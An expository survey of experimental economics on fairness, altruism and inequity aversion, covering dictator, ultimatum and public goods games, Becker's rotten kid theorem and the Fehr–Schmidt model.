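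In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe, Keith Shachat and Vernon Smith tested how scrutiny affects giving. Under ordinary conditions, 22 of 48 dictators, or 46 per cent, gave at least $3 out of $10. When the experimenter could not find out who had given what, only 12 of 77 did so, or 16 per cent. Hoffman and her colleagues concluded that much of the apparent generosity came from concern about what others might think.

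John List and colleagues concealed decisions in another way, by telling participants to answer "no" if they had decided not to contribute to a public good or if their mother was born in the first half of the year. A "no" therefore did not reveal whether someone had refused to contribute. More people contributed when their decisions were less anonymous.

Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler found that showing a picture of a pair of eyes on the screen raised the share of dictators who gave something from 55 to 88 per cent. But when Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the many later studies of such pictures in 2017, they found no overall increase in generosity.

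The double-blind result has not held up well either. In 1998, Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Rami Zwick found no sign that observation by the experimenter affected giving, and thought that earlier studies disagreed because their written instructions differed. George Loewenstein has suggested that elaborate secrecy may lead participants to think the experimenter expects them to be selfish.

Franziska Barmettler, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder (2012), in *Big experimenter is watching you!*, tried to avoid this problem by changing only the anonymity. They found no significant effect in the dictator, ultimatum or trust game. Hoffman's figures suggest that fear of the experimenter's opinion accounts for about two thirds of gifts of $3 or more, while the 2012 results suggest it accounts for little or nothing. The 2012 study is the better comparison because its procedures were otherwise identical.

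### Larger sums

If people are fair mainly because fairness costs them little money in the laboratory, they should be less fair when more money is at stake. Levitt and List expect this, although they acknowledge that theories differ. In Matthew Rabin's model, concern for fairness disappears when the stakes are high enough, whereas John Ledyard described a model in which the stakes make no difference.

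Dictators give a smaller share of much larger sums. Levitt and List cite an experiment in which the median gift fell from 40 to 20 per cent of the sum as the sum rose from $10 to $100, though in dollars the gift rose from $4 to $20. Another experiment found no noticeable difference between sums of $10 and $40.

Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth (1998) raised the stakes in ultimatum games in Slovakia from 60 koruna to 1,500, about eight days' wages for a typical worker. Responders became more willing to accept unequal offers of every size. One would expect this of people who care about both fairness and money, because punishing a stingy proposer by rejecting a fifth of the sum costs 12 koruna in the smallest game and 300 in the largest.

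High stakes do not make people wholly selfish. Fehr and Charness cite studies in which people still behaved unselfishly with up to $10,000 at stake. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) explain contributions by self-interest in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, but they also say that larger stakes have generally made little difference. Their references include a 2019 meta-analysis of ultimatum and dictator offers by Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay.

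### Why contributions decline

The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from public goods games, where contributions usually start fairly high and fall with repetition. One explanation is that participants are selfish but confused, and gradually discover that contributing loses them money. Another is that they are conditional cooperators, who contribute to the extent that others do and give less as they discover that others are giving little.

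Fischbacher and Gächter looked for conditional cooperators by asking participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. As Andreozzi summarises the results, more than half said they would contribute more if others did, about 30 per cent would contribute nothing whatever the others did, and hardly anyone was unconditionally generous.

Contributions can decline even if nobody is selfish. In 2010 Fischbacher and Gächter found that most conditional cooperators are imperfect, meaning that they only partly match what others give. Suppose each member of a group contributes 80 per cent of the others' average contribution in the previous round. If they all start at 10 tokens, they give 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and only about 1.3 in the tenth, even though nobody has learned anything new about the payoffs.

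The learning explanation also does not easily explain an effect that Andreoni discovered in 1988. After contributions had fallen, they jumped again when he unexpectedly announced a new series of rounds. People who had learned that contributing was a mistake should not have forgotten it so soon, but conditional cooperators might have hoped that the group would contribute more this time.

Andreozzi replies on Binmore's behalf that if contributions are low for most of each series, a person who contributes in the first few rounds loses only a few cents, which may be too little to teach her anything. In 2022, Maxwell Burton-Chellew reported that the jump in contributions after a restart disappeared when group members could not see one another's contributions, but still occurred when people knew they were playing with computers. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes the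 effect to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs.

### Playing with computers

Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban compared people playing a public goods game in ordinary groups with people who knew that their groupmates were computer programs. Participants had no reason to be kind to a computer, so Houser and Kurzban attributed contributions in the computer groups to confusion. They concluded in 2002 that confusion accounted for about half of all contributions in the ordinary groups.

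In 2016, Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West re-examined conditional cooperation by telling people that their groupmates were computers and asking how much they would contribute for each possible contribution by the computers. Many still said that they would give more if the computers gave more. This casts doubt on the usual method of counting conditional cooperators, since some of the people it counts evidently have no wish to repay anyone.

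People's answers also change with practice. Andreozzi and colleagues asked the same questions before every round instead of only at the start. Most participants looked like conditional cooperators early on, but by the tenth round about 60 per cent looked purely selfish. A conditional cooperator may stop contributing because others have stopped, but her stated plan for what to do if they all contribute should stay the same. Conditional cooperation therefore explains the fall in contributions more easily than the change in plans, unless disappointment makes people less willing to cooperate even with those who do.

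Burton-Chellew and Guérin tried to separate the two explanations without using computers in the main game. They had 616 people in Lausanne play nine rounds in groups of four. After each round, people in some groups saw only what the group's members had contributed, people in others saw only their own earnings, and the rest saw both or neither.

Anyone who understands the game can work out her earnings from the contributions. If all four players contribute 10 of their 20 tokens, each earns 20 − 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 26. Seeing her earnings should therefore not change her behaviour. But contributions fell by 1.7 percentage points more per round when people saw only their earnings than when they saw only contributions, which adds up to nearly 14 points by the ninth round. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that people were mainly learning how to make money. Such learning probably explains part of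 the difference, but seeing their earnings may also draw people's attention to money they already knew they were giving up.

Other researchers hide the game altogether. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, participants decide how much to contribute without knowing that they are in a public goods game, and receive payoffs based on its formula. According to Burton-Chellew and Guérin, contributions in such experiments decline much as they do in the ordinary game, and only learning from payoffs can explain the decline. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) reports an experiment that also limited what players knew, but finds that simple learning could not produce the pattern usually attributed to conditional cooperators.

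### The dispute since 2024

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants more training before they played. Only 2.5 per cent of participants in one experiment and 4 per cent in another failed a question about which contribution would earn them the most. Participants contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, not confusion, play the crucial role in games with other people.

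Two groups of critics replied within months. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) noted that 74 per cent of participants in the second experiment had failed a different question, which Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used. It asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what others contribute. It does not, because a player gets back 0.4 of each token she contributes, whatever the others do. Participants may get this wrong if they think their own contribution will influence what others contribute in the same round. Strømland and colleagues also cited a study of 2,042 people in which about 40 per cent misunderstood the game even after passing a quiz.

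Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang and colleagues had no group with the usual, shorter training, so they could not show that training had reduced confusion. The participants also contributed substantial amounts to computers, which Wang and colleagues think social norms may explain. If so, these contributions support Binmore's claim that people apply norms where those norms make no sense, but do not prove that the participants were confused.

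Asking people whether they understood a game is unlikely to establish whether they did, because people who have misunderstood it often don't know it. In the experiments reported in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 per cent of participants said that they had not fully understood the task, and excluding them did not change the results. The main result, that participants did not contribute more when each token did the group more good, is hard to reconcile with simple altruism.

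Wang's comparison of humans with computers is the best evidence that error is not the whole explanation, since people facing the same payoffs gave more when other people would benefit. Houser and Kurzban's estimate still seems a fair guide for untrained groups, where about half of contributions may come from something other than concern for the group, but it would be a mistake to apply that figure to every game.

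### Error and consistent choice

Errors can look like generosity because a selfish person's best choice is often to contribute nothing, so any error means contributing something. Suppose everyone is selfish, but some people choose at random from 0 to 20 tokens, giving 10 on average. About two thirds of the group would have to choose at random to produce the average of 6.7 tokens that Fischbacher and colleagues observed.

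Random error is a less convincing explanation in simpler games. If 40 per cent of dictators chose at random and the rest gave nothing, the average gift would be the usual 20 per cent, but this would not explain why so many people give exactly half. Responders in the ultimatum game have only two options, and they reject small offers far more often than equal ones. People may be more careless when a mistake costs less, but carelessness alone should not lead them to reject a small offer more than half the time.

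James Andreoni and John Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, looked for error by checking whether each person's gifts were consistent. They gave 176 students a series of dictator games in which the number of tokens and the price of giving varied. For example, when a token was worth one point to the dictator and two to the recipient, giving a point cost the dictator half a point. When those values were reversed, it cost two points. Each point was worth ten cents.

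They then applied the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Suppose Ann has 60 tokens to divide between herself and Ben. When each token is worth one point to her and two to Ben, she keeps 50 and passes 10, so she gets 50 points and Ben gets 20. When each token is worth two points to her and one to Ben, she keeps 10 and passes 50, so she gets 20 points and Ben gets 50.

No single ranking in which more points are better can explain both of these choices. In the first game she chose 50–20 when she could have had 20–50 with tokens to spare, and in the second she chose 20–50 when she could have had 50–20 with tokens to spare. GARP rules out such contradictions, including those that arise only through a chain of several choices. If a person's choices satisfy GARP, some well-behaved utility function over the two payoffs could have produced them all.

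About 90 per cent of the students never violated the axiom, and all but three were consistent once Andreoni and Miller allowed for small errors. Most people choosing at random would have violated the axiom. The students' choices followed different patterns, however. About 23 per cent always kept everything, 14 per cent always equalised the payoffs, and 6 per cent gave tokens to whoever would get more points from them. The rest behaved roughly like one of these groups.

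This is strong evidence that most gifts are not random mistakes, but weaker evidence about motives, because someone who always keeps everything also satisfies GARP, and someone who gives steadily to please the experimenter may too. Consistent choices can also contain a consistent bias. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, Niklas Witzig (2024) had people choose between taking money for themselves and giving money to someone else. When they had to do sums to work out the amounts, they responded less to changes in the payments and chose in the other person's favour more often. Witzig found a similar shift when people only compared numbers and nobody else's payoff was involved, so the extra generosity probably came from difficulty judging the amounts.

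## Altruism: valuing another person's welfare for its own sake

Francis Edgeworth used a weight on another person's payoff, like Sobel's λ, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), where he imagined two people who bargain with each other but also care about each other. Each maximises his own utility plus the other's multiplied by a fraction, which Edgeworth called a "coefficient of effective sympathy". If the fraction is 0 for both, they are selfish. If it is 1 for both, they both want the largest possible sum of their utilities, so they have nothing to bargain about.

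Economists did little with the idea until Becker (1974) built a general theory on it in *A Theory of Social Interactions*. Becker treats other people's circumstances as something a person can spend money on, like food or housing. Suppose Ann has $100, Ben has $20, and Ann cares about Ben. Since she can give him money, she is in effect choosing how to divide $120, except that she can't take any of Ben's $20. Becker calls the $120 her social income. If she wants to keep two thirds of it, she gives Ben $20, and they end up with $80 and $40.

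Ann could care about Ben in any of three ways. She may care about how much money he has, whatever he does with it. She may care about what he consumes, judged by her own standards, and so be glad when he buys vegetables and sorry when he buys cigarettes. Or she may care about his utility, in which case she values the cigarettes according to how much he enjoys them. Economists call the second kind of concern paternalistic and the third pure altruism. Most laboratory games hand out only money, so they rarely show which kind of concern motivates the players.

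### When two people care about each other's happiness

If Ann cares about Ben's utility and Ben cares about hers, each one's happiness depends on the other's. Let u₁ and u₂ be what Ann and Ben get from their own consumption, and let a and b be the weights they put on each other's overall utility:

U₁ = u₁ + aU₂
U₂ = u₂ + bU₁.

Putting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = u₁ + au₂ + abU₁, and therefore

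U₁ = (u₁ + au₂)/(1 − ab).

With a = b = 0.5, this is U₁ = (4/3)u₁ + (2/3)u₂. Suppose Ann eats a meal worth 3 units to her. Ben gains 1.5 from seeing her happy, she gains 0.75 from his pleasure, he gains 0.375 from that, and so on. In total, Ann gains 4 units and Ben gains 2.

The product ab is the part of a feeling that survives the trip to the other person and back, so it has to be below 1 for the echoes to die away. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, give two examples of what goes wrong otherwise. If each person's utility is 1 plus the other's, then U₁ = 2 + U₁, which no number satisfies. If both weights are 2, the formula gives U₁ = −(u₁ + 2u₂)/3, so two people who adore each other would both be happier with less. (One weight alone can exceed 1. A mother with a = 1.5 and a child with b = 0.5 have ab = 0.75.)

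Ann's choices reveal very little of this. The number 1 − ab is positive and the same for every option, so dividing by it doesn't change which option she ranks first. She chooses as she would if she maximised u₁ + au₂, whether Ben loves her or is indifferent to her. An experimenter who watches her divide money with Ben can estimate a, but can't tell whether she cares about his overall happiness or only about what he gets from his own consumption.

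Caring about someone's utility differs from caring about their consumption when a third person is involved. Suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.5 on Ben's utility, Ben puts 0.5 on Cara's, and nobody has any other attachments. Ann's utility is then u₁ + 0.5u₂ + 0.25u₃, and she will make small sacrifices for Cara, but only for Ben's sake. If Ben falls out with Cara, Ann's weight on Cara drops to zero. If Ann had instead put weights of 0.5 and 0.25 directly on Ben's and Cara's consumption, the quarrel would make no difference to her. A single set of choices can't separate the two theories, so an experimenter has to change Ben's feelings or Ann's beliefs about them. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, works out which systems of linked utilities lead to the same preferences over who gets what.

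The limit on how much weight each person can put on each of the others is also lower in larger groups. If three people each put a weight of 0.5 on both of the others, every pair easily passes the two-person test, since ab is only 0.25. But each person's happiness then includes the full average of the other two's, so the effects they have on each other never die out. Keeping the sum of each person's weights on everyone else below 1 is enough to prevent this.

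### The rotten kid theorem

Becker's best-known result is that one caring person can make a whole family behave unselfishly. For example, a parent earns $100,000 and has two selfish children, Rob and Kate, who earn $10,000 each. The parent cares about both children and gives them enough money that each ends up with a quarter of the family's income, leaving the parent with half. Rob can do something that costs him $4,000 and earns Kate $8,000, or something that earns him $4,000 and costs her $8,000.

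| Thousands of dollars | Rob does neither | Rob helps Kate | Rob harms Kate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob's earnings | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Kate's earnings | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| Family income | 120 | 124 | 116 |
| Parent's gift to Rob | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Parent's gift to Kate | 20 | 13 | 27 |
| Rob ends up with | 30 | 31 | 29 |

Rob helps his sister because he gains from it, so he doesn't need to love her. The parent doesn't need to threaten him or even know what he did, as long as the parent sees what everyone has earned. Becker remarks that a family therefore needs less love. The arrangement also insures its members against misfortune, because the others share part of any one member's loss.

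The argument needs several conditions. *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) sets them out as a two-stage game in which the children act first and the parent distributes money afterwards. The parent must want each child to have more when the family is richer, and must give every child something, whatever the children do. That last condition would fail if Rob earned $50,000, because the family would have $160,000 and the parent would want him to have only $40,000. The parent can't take the difference from him, so Rob would get no gift, and helping Kate would simply cost him $4,000.

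The children must also care only about the money they end up with. Suppose Rob gives up his job, and the free time makes every dollar he spends worth 1.2 times as much to him. Family income falls to $110,000. If the parent keeps to the same shares, Rob gets $27,500, which is worth $33,000 to him, while Kate and the parent are both poorer. Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, found the exact condition that rules this out. Each child's utility must have the form

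uᵢ = A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a),

where xᵢ is the child's spending and a now stands for everything the family members do. An extra dollar may be worth more or less depending on what they do, but it has to be worth the same to every child. Rob breaks the condition by raising the value of a dollar to himself alone.

*The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) relaxes this condition but requires the parent to treat the children's utilities as substitutes for each other. Other work has found that the theorem can fail when children choose how much to save, because a child who spends everything now can expect a larger gift later. It can also fail for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether the family should move. Cornes and Silva argued in *Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection* (1999) that the theorem holds when the children contribute to something the whole family shares. According to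 a published comment on their paper, this argument works only if every child contributes some but not all of what they have, which happens only in very particular cases, such as when the children are exactly alike. The theorem is best read as showing that generosity can give selfish people a reason to cooperate, and it is a poor guide to how often families do.

### Why a tax-funded gift should displace a private one

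The same reasoning implies that, under pure altruism, each dollar of tax-funded help displaces a dollar of private help. In the earlier example, Ann has $100 and gives $20 to Ben, who has $20. If the government taxes Ann $15 and gives it to Ben, they have $85 and $35 before any gift. The total is still $120, and Ann still prefers to divide it into $80 for herself and $40 for Ben. She therefore cuts her gift to $5, and Ben is no better off than before the tax.

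The prediction holds only if Ann would have given at least as much as the tax. A tax of $30 would leave Ann with $70 and Ben with $50, and she couldn't undo it. The money must also come from Ann. If Ben receives $15 from somewhere else, the total rises to $135, Ann wants $90 for herself and $45 for Ben, and her gift falls by only $10.

Robert Barro extended the argument to whole generations in 1974. If parents leave bequests because they care about their children, a government that borrows now and taxes the children later changes nothing, because the parents will leave correspondingly more. Douglas Bernheim and Kyle Bagwell objected in 1988 that, by the same reasoning, hardly any redistribution would have any effect. When both spouses' parents leave money to a couple, the marriage links the two families' finances, and marriages connect almost everybody to everybody else. Bernheim and Bagwell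 found the conclusion about redistribution implausible, so they doubted that such unbroken chains of giving exist.

Becker noted one exception in a footnote. If Ann also values the gift itself, for instance because it wins her approval, redistribution will change what both of them consume. Later economists developed this idea into the theory of warm glow.

Becker's own evidence was about how giving changes with income. Ann's gift should rise by a larger percentage than her income, because Ben's $20 doesn't grow with it. If she earns 10 per cent more, she gives nearly 17 per cent more. Becker cites estimates by Michael Taussig from 1962, in which giving was 1.3 to 3.1 per cent higher for each 1 per cent of extra income, depending on the income class. Robert Schwartz, who studied American giving from 1929 to 1966, found that giving rose less with donors' incomes when recipients' incomes rose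 too. Both findings fit altruism, but the first would also fit people who treat giving as a luxury and care little about what it achieves.

Altruists may even want the tax, because private giving can be too low by everyone's own standards. Bergstrom (1970), in *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers*, points out that if Ann and Ben both care about Cara, her income is like a public good to them. If each values a dollar for Cara at 60 cents, neither will give her a dollar alone, but both gain if they pay 50 cents each.

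This doesn't contradict Ray and Vohra's main theorem, because the theorem covers only people who affect one another solely through their utilities, and a gift changes Cara's consumption directly. Ray and Vohra prove that when the links between utilities are weak enough to settle down, nobody in an equilibrium can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

### What people want and what is good for them

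Someone who cares about what Ben consumes rather than how happy he is will want to give him particular things. Becker's examples are parents who pay for education or housing, and people who don't want a beggar to spend their money on drink.

Restricting how a gift can be spent often has no effect. If Ben already spends $50 a week on food and Ann gives him a $20 food voucher, he can buy the same food and spend the $20 he saves on cigarettes, just as he could if she gave him cash. The voucher changes his diet more than cash would only if it exceeds what he would have spent on food, and it is then worth less to him than the same amount of cash. Givers who understand this look for other means of control. Becker suggests that some parents watch their children's school grades for signs of effort, or hold back a bequest so that the children spend sensibly in the meantime.

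Experiments show that people override others' wishes. Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels (2021) let participants decide which sums of money, paid at earlier or later dates, other people could choose from. Participants often removed the impatient options, although they could have offered advice instead, and they believed they were helping. They seemed to be steering others towards their own ideals.

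In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) studied the related question of whether people take the same risks for others as for themselves. They found a sure sum and a lottery that a participant liked equally well for herself, then measured how much of her own money she would give up for another participant to receive each. If she gives up more for the sure sum than for the lottery, she is more cautious on the other person's behalf than on her own.

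This was the most common pattern, and people were also more impatient for others than for themselves. Earlier studies had disagreed about risk. Sujoy Chakravarty and colleagues found in 2011 that management students in India took more risks with other people's money, while a 2009 study by Reynolds and colleagues found the reverse. In both studies, choosing for somebody else cost the chooser nothing, so a selfish person had no reason to choose carefully, and researchers couldn't tell who didn't care. Agranov and colleagues found that the costly choices in their study were more consistent and better predicted further choices, which makes their result more credible. But it isn't clear evidence of paternalism, because a person who doesn't know what a stranger wants may choose the safer option out of respect for the stranger's wishes.

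The two experiments' results on patience also seem to conflict, but they measured different preferences. A person may want others to be patient and still prefer to give a stranger the money today.

### Whether to count concern for others

The distinction between kinds of altruism matters for public policy because governments often decide whether to build something by adding up what people would pay for it. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) starts with a couple, Alice and Bob, who could rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. The larger flat has a study only Alice would use and a lounge only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 more for the other to have theirs. The benefits come to $200 if they count only their own enjoyment and $300 if they include their pleasure in each other's.

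Alice and Bob should refuse the lounge. If they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them, so each is $25 worse off and sorry that the other is too. The $300 figure is wrong because it includes Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but leaves out her regret at his rent. If each feels half of the other's costs as well as half of the other's benefits, the total benefit is $300 and the total cost is $375. The cost exceeds the benefit, as it does when we count only their own benefits of $200 and the rent of $250.

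Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Anne Forrest surveyed people in Greensboro, North Carolina, who said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. Paul Milgrom argued that analysts should not count this concern for others, and Michael Hanemann replied that it is as legitimate a reason for valuing something as any other.

Bergstrom sides mostly with Milgrom, with a qualification. When altruism respects other people's own preferences, any project whose private benefits exceed its cost could make everyone better off. But some projects that fail this test could do so too, because people may gladly accept a loss if it helps someone they care about. (Giving that person money might help even more.)

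Paternalistic concern changes the answer. If Alice wants Bob to have a lounge but doesn't care how much money he has left, the rent he pays doesn't bother her. Each of them gets $150 of value for $125, so they should take the flat. Michael Jones-Lee reached a similar conclusion about risks to life. When people care specifically about others' safety, counting only what each person would pay for their own safety gives too low a value. Hanemann's position is therefore stronger for paternalistic concern than for pure altruism, although it is odd that concern which respects the other person's own preferences should count for less.

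A separate objection is that counting people's concern for others is unfair. Suppose Ann and Ben each put a weight of 0.5 on Cara's utility, and Cara cares only about herself. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the utilities Ann, Ben and Cara get from their own lives, total utility is u₁ + u₂ + 2u₃. Relieving Cara's headache then counts for twice as much as relieving Ann's, only because more people care about Cara. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that utilitarian arguments count some people twice when they include preferences about other people's lives. Leaving such preferences out restores equal weights, but it ignores something Ann and Ben want. Anyone who includes affection also has to decide whether to include malice, which would make an unpopular person's suffering count in favour of a policy.

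### Paying to make others worse off

Malice is also hard to explain with altruism. Fehr and Schmidt define an altruist as someone whose utility always rises with other people's resources, whatever those people have done. Such a person would never reject an offer in the ultimatum game. With λ = 0.5, accepting $1 out of $10 gives an altruistic responder a utility of 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, and refusing gives her nothing. She has even more reason to accept than a selfish responder does, yet real responders often refuse such offers.

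Becker's theory allows for people who pay to harm others, because the weight a person places on someone else's circumstances can be negative. It predicts that such people will do less harm when harming costs more, and Becker cites evidence that assaults and murders are rarer where punishment is more likely. If envy were so strong that people cared only about their relative position, as Thorstein Veblen thought, a 10 per cent rise in everyone's income would leave nobody better off.

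A person can love her children and envy her neighbours, but she knows nothing about an anonymous stranger that would make her love him when she is the dictator and hate him when she is the responder. Even if altruists do the giving and spiteful people do the rejecting, fixed feelings can't explain why responders reject an 80–20 split more often when the proposer could have offered an equal one.

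## Concern for how payoffs are distributed

People who give money away in one game and destroy it in another may be acting on the same attitude in both, a concern for how the payoffs compare. Someone who dislikes inequality has a reason to share $10 when she holds all of it and to refuse $1 when the other person would keep $9.

A theory of this kind must also explain why people look selfish in markets. According to *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2001), Vernon Smith hoped his experimental markets would discredit competitive price theory, but they supported it. In 1991, Alvin Roth and colleagues had nine proposers compete to offer one responder a share of some money, and the responder could accept or reject only the highest offer. In all four countries where they ran the game, the responder was receiving almost all the money after five or six rounds. Ultimatum games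 in the same countries ended in much more equal divisions.

Public goods games raise a similar puzzle. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, averaged the results of many such games and found that 73 per cent of players contributed nothing in the last round. But when Fehr and Gächter let players punish each other, about 80 per cent contributed everything in the last round. Fehr and Schmidt explain the difference by arguing that some people dislike inequality while others are selfish, and that which group shapes everyone's behaviour depends on the rules of the game.

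### Two weights on the other person's payoff

Fehr and Charness describe preferences over the division of money between two people with a pair of weights, here called σ and ρ:

Uᵢ = (1 − σ)πᵢ + σπⱼ when i is behind (πᵢ < πⱼ)
Uᵢ = (1 − ρ)πᵢ + ρπⱼ when i is ahead or level (πᵢ ≥ πⱼ).

The signs of the two weights distinguish the main types of person.

| Type | σ (behind) | ρ (ahead) | What the person will pay for |
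|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Altruistic | positive | positive | Helping the other person in either position |
| Spiteful | negative | negative | Hurting the other person in either position |
| Inequity-averse | negative | positive | Helping when ahead, hurting when behind |

The sizes of the weights determine how much the person will pay. With ρ = 0.4, someone who is ahead will give up $1 if the other person gains at least $1.50. With σ = −0.5, someone who is behind will give up $1 if the other person loses at least $3. (Since the weights in each line add up to 1, a ρ of one third means the same as a λ of one half in Sobel's formula.)

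Psychologists had long used a scale called social value orientation, which classifies people who care about others as either cooperative or competitive. Fehr and Charness point out that the scale has no category for someone who is generous when ahead and hostile when behind.

### The Fehr–Schmidt model

Fehr and Schmidt's formula for two people is

Uᵢ = πᵢ − α max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − β max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0).

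Each "max" term equals the gap between the payoffs if the gap is positive, and zero otherwise. A person who is behind therefore loses α units of utility for every dollar of the gap, and a person who is ahead loses β. If Ann has $2, Ben has $8 and Ann's α is 0.5, her utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. The two weights are σ = −α and ρ = β.

In a group of n people, the person compares herself with each of the others and averages the gaps:

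Uᵢ = πᵢ − [α/(n − 1)] Σ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − [β/(n − 1)] Σ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0),

where Σ adds up the terms for all the others. She doesn't care about gaps between other people.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. They base this partly on a 1989 study in which George Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Max Bazerman asked people to rank possible divisions of money. People strongly disliked being behind, and many also disliked being ahead, though less strongly. A β of 1 would mean that someone who is ahead would throw away a dollar to reduce her lead, which seems implausible. α has no similar limit. Someone with an α of 4 will give up $1 to take $1.25 from a person who has more. Fehr and Schmidt accept that some people enjoy being ahead, but leave them out because they would hardly change the outcome of the games they analyze.

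In the ultimatum game, let the sum be 1 and the offer be s, which is less than one half. A responder who accepts ends up behind by 1 − 2s, so her utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If she rejects, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore accepts only if

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 0.5, she rejects any offer below a quarter of the money, and with α = 1, any offer below a third. She never rejects an equal split, however high α is.

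To work out the best offer for a proposer, Fehr and Schmidt imagine a population that roughly matches the results of ultimatum experiments. In it, 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. A selfish proposer who offers a quarter of the money earns 45 per cent of it on average, because he keeps three quarters but only 60 per cent of responders accept. If he offers a third, 90 per cent accept and he earns 60 per cent on average. If he offers four ninths, everyone accepts but he earns only about 56 per cent. Even a selfish proposer therefore does best by offering a third.

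A dictator does not have to worry about rejection. Each dollar she gives away lowers her payoff by $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so her utility changes by 2β − 1. She therefore keeps giving until the payoffs are equal if β is above one half, and gives nothing if it is below.

The model fits dictators' gifts badly. In a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 per cent of dictators gave nothing and 20 per cent gave half, but the other 60 per cent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest changing the model so that utility falls more than proportionally as the gap in payoffs grows. For example, if being ahead by g dollars lowers a dictator's utility by g²/24 and she has $10 to divide, her utility is about 5.8 if she gives nothing, 6.5 if she gives $2 and 5 if she gives half, so she gives $2. This version can explain the intermediate gifts, but it lacks the simple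 threshold that made the original model's prediction easy to check.

Public goods games have a threshold too. In the game where four players have 20 tokens each and every contributed token pays each of them 0.4, suppose Ann is ahead because she has contributed less than the others. Contributing another token costs her 0.6 and earns each of the others 0.4, so her lead over each of them shrinks by 1. She gains only if her β is at least 0.6. More generally, a player may contribute only if β is at least 1 minus the return per token.

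Even then, she contributes only if the others do. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara contribute everything and Dan contributes nothing. By keeping back one token, Ann earns 0.6 more, falls behind Dan by one token less and gets one token ahead of Ben and Cara. Her utility changes by

0.6 + α/3 − 2β/3,

which is positive for every α and β that the model allows. She therefore cuts her contribution. Ben and Cara have the same reason to cut theirs, and in equilibrium nobody contributes. One selfish player is enough to stop three fair-minded ones from cooperating.

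Punishment can reverse this. Suppose it costs 0.2 tokens to take one token from Dan. If Ann takes 25 tokens from him, she pays 5 and they both end up with 19. Dan would have earned 32 by contributing, so he loses by free riding. Ann will punish him if her α is above 1.5, even though this puts her behind Ben and Cara, who pay nothing. A strong dislike of being behind therefore makes cooperation easier when players can punish each other, although it makes cooperation harder when they can't.

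Since about 40 per cent of proposers in ultimatum games offer half, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 40 per cent of people have a β above one half. Only 2.6 per cent of randomly formed groups of four would then consist entirely of such people, so the model predicts that almost nobody contributes when players can't punish. They calculate that 61 per cent of groups could sustain full cooperation when players can punish.

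Both figures roughly match the experiments, which is impressive for a model with two parameters. But Fehr and Schmidt built the model to explain these games, so the match is not an independent test. They acknowledge that the model describes only the behaviour people settle into, and can't explain why contributions start high and then fall.

### Why fair-minded people accept 3 per cent

The same preferences can produce very unequal outcomes when people compete. Suppose a proposer has $100 and offers $3 to two responders, Ann and Ben. If both accept, chance decides who gets the $3. Ann and Ben each have a β of two thirds and an α of 2. With that α, either would refuse less than $40 in an ordinary ultimatum game.

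If Ann rejects and Ben accepts, she has nothing, the proposer has $97 and Ben has $3. Her utility is 0 − (2/2) × (97 + 3) = −100. If she gets the $3 herself, she is $94 behind the proposer and $3 ahead of Ben, so her utility is 3 − 94 − 1 = −92. When both accept, these two outcomes are equally likely.

| Ann's utility | Ann accepts | Ann rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Ben accepts | −96 | −100 |
| Ben rejects | −92 | 0 |

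If Ann expects Ben to accept, she accepts too, because she can't prevent the outcome she hates and accepting at least gives her a chance of $3. If she expects him to reject, she prefers to reject as well. Two such responders who trusted each other could refuse any offer below $37.50, but a single selfish responder would make their refusal pointless. In Fehr and Schmidt's imagined population, 83 per cent of groups of five responders would contain at least one person with an α of 0.

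Werner Güth, Nadège Marchand and Jean-Louis Rullière ran a game of this kind in 1997. By the fifth and last round, 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer was 15 per cent. Fehr and Charness cite a 2009 study by Urs Fischbacher, Christina Fong and Ernst Fehr as evidence that responders' beliefs about their rivals largely explain why they accept so little.

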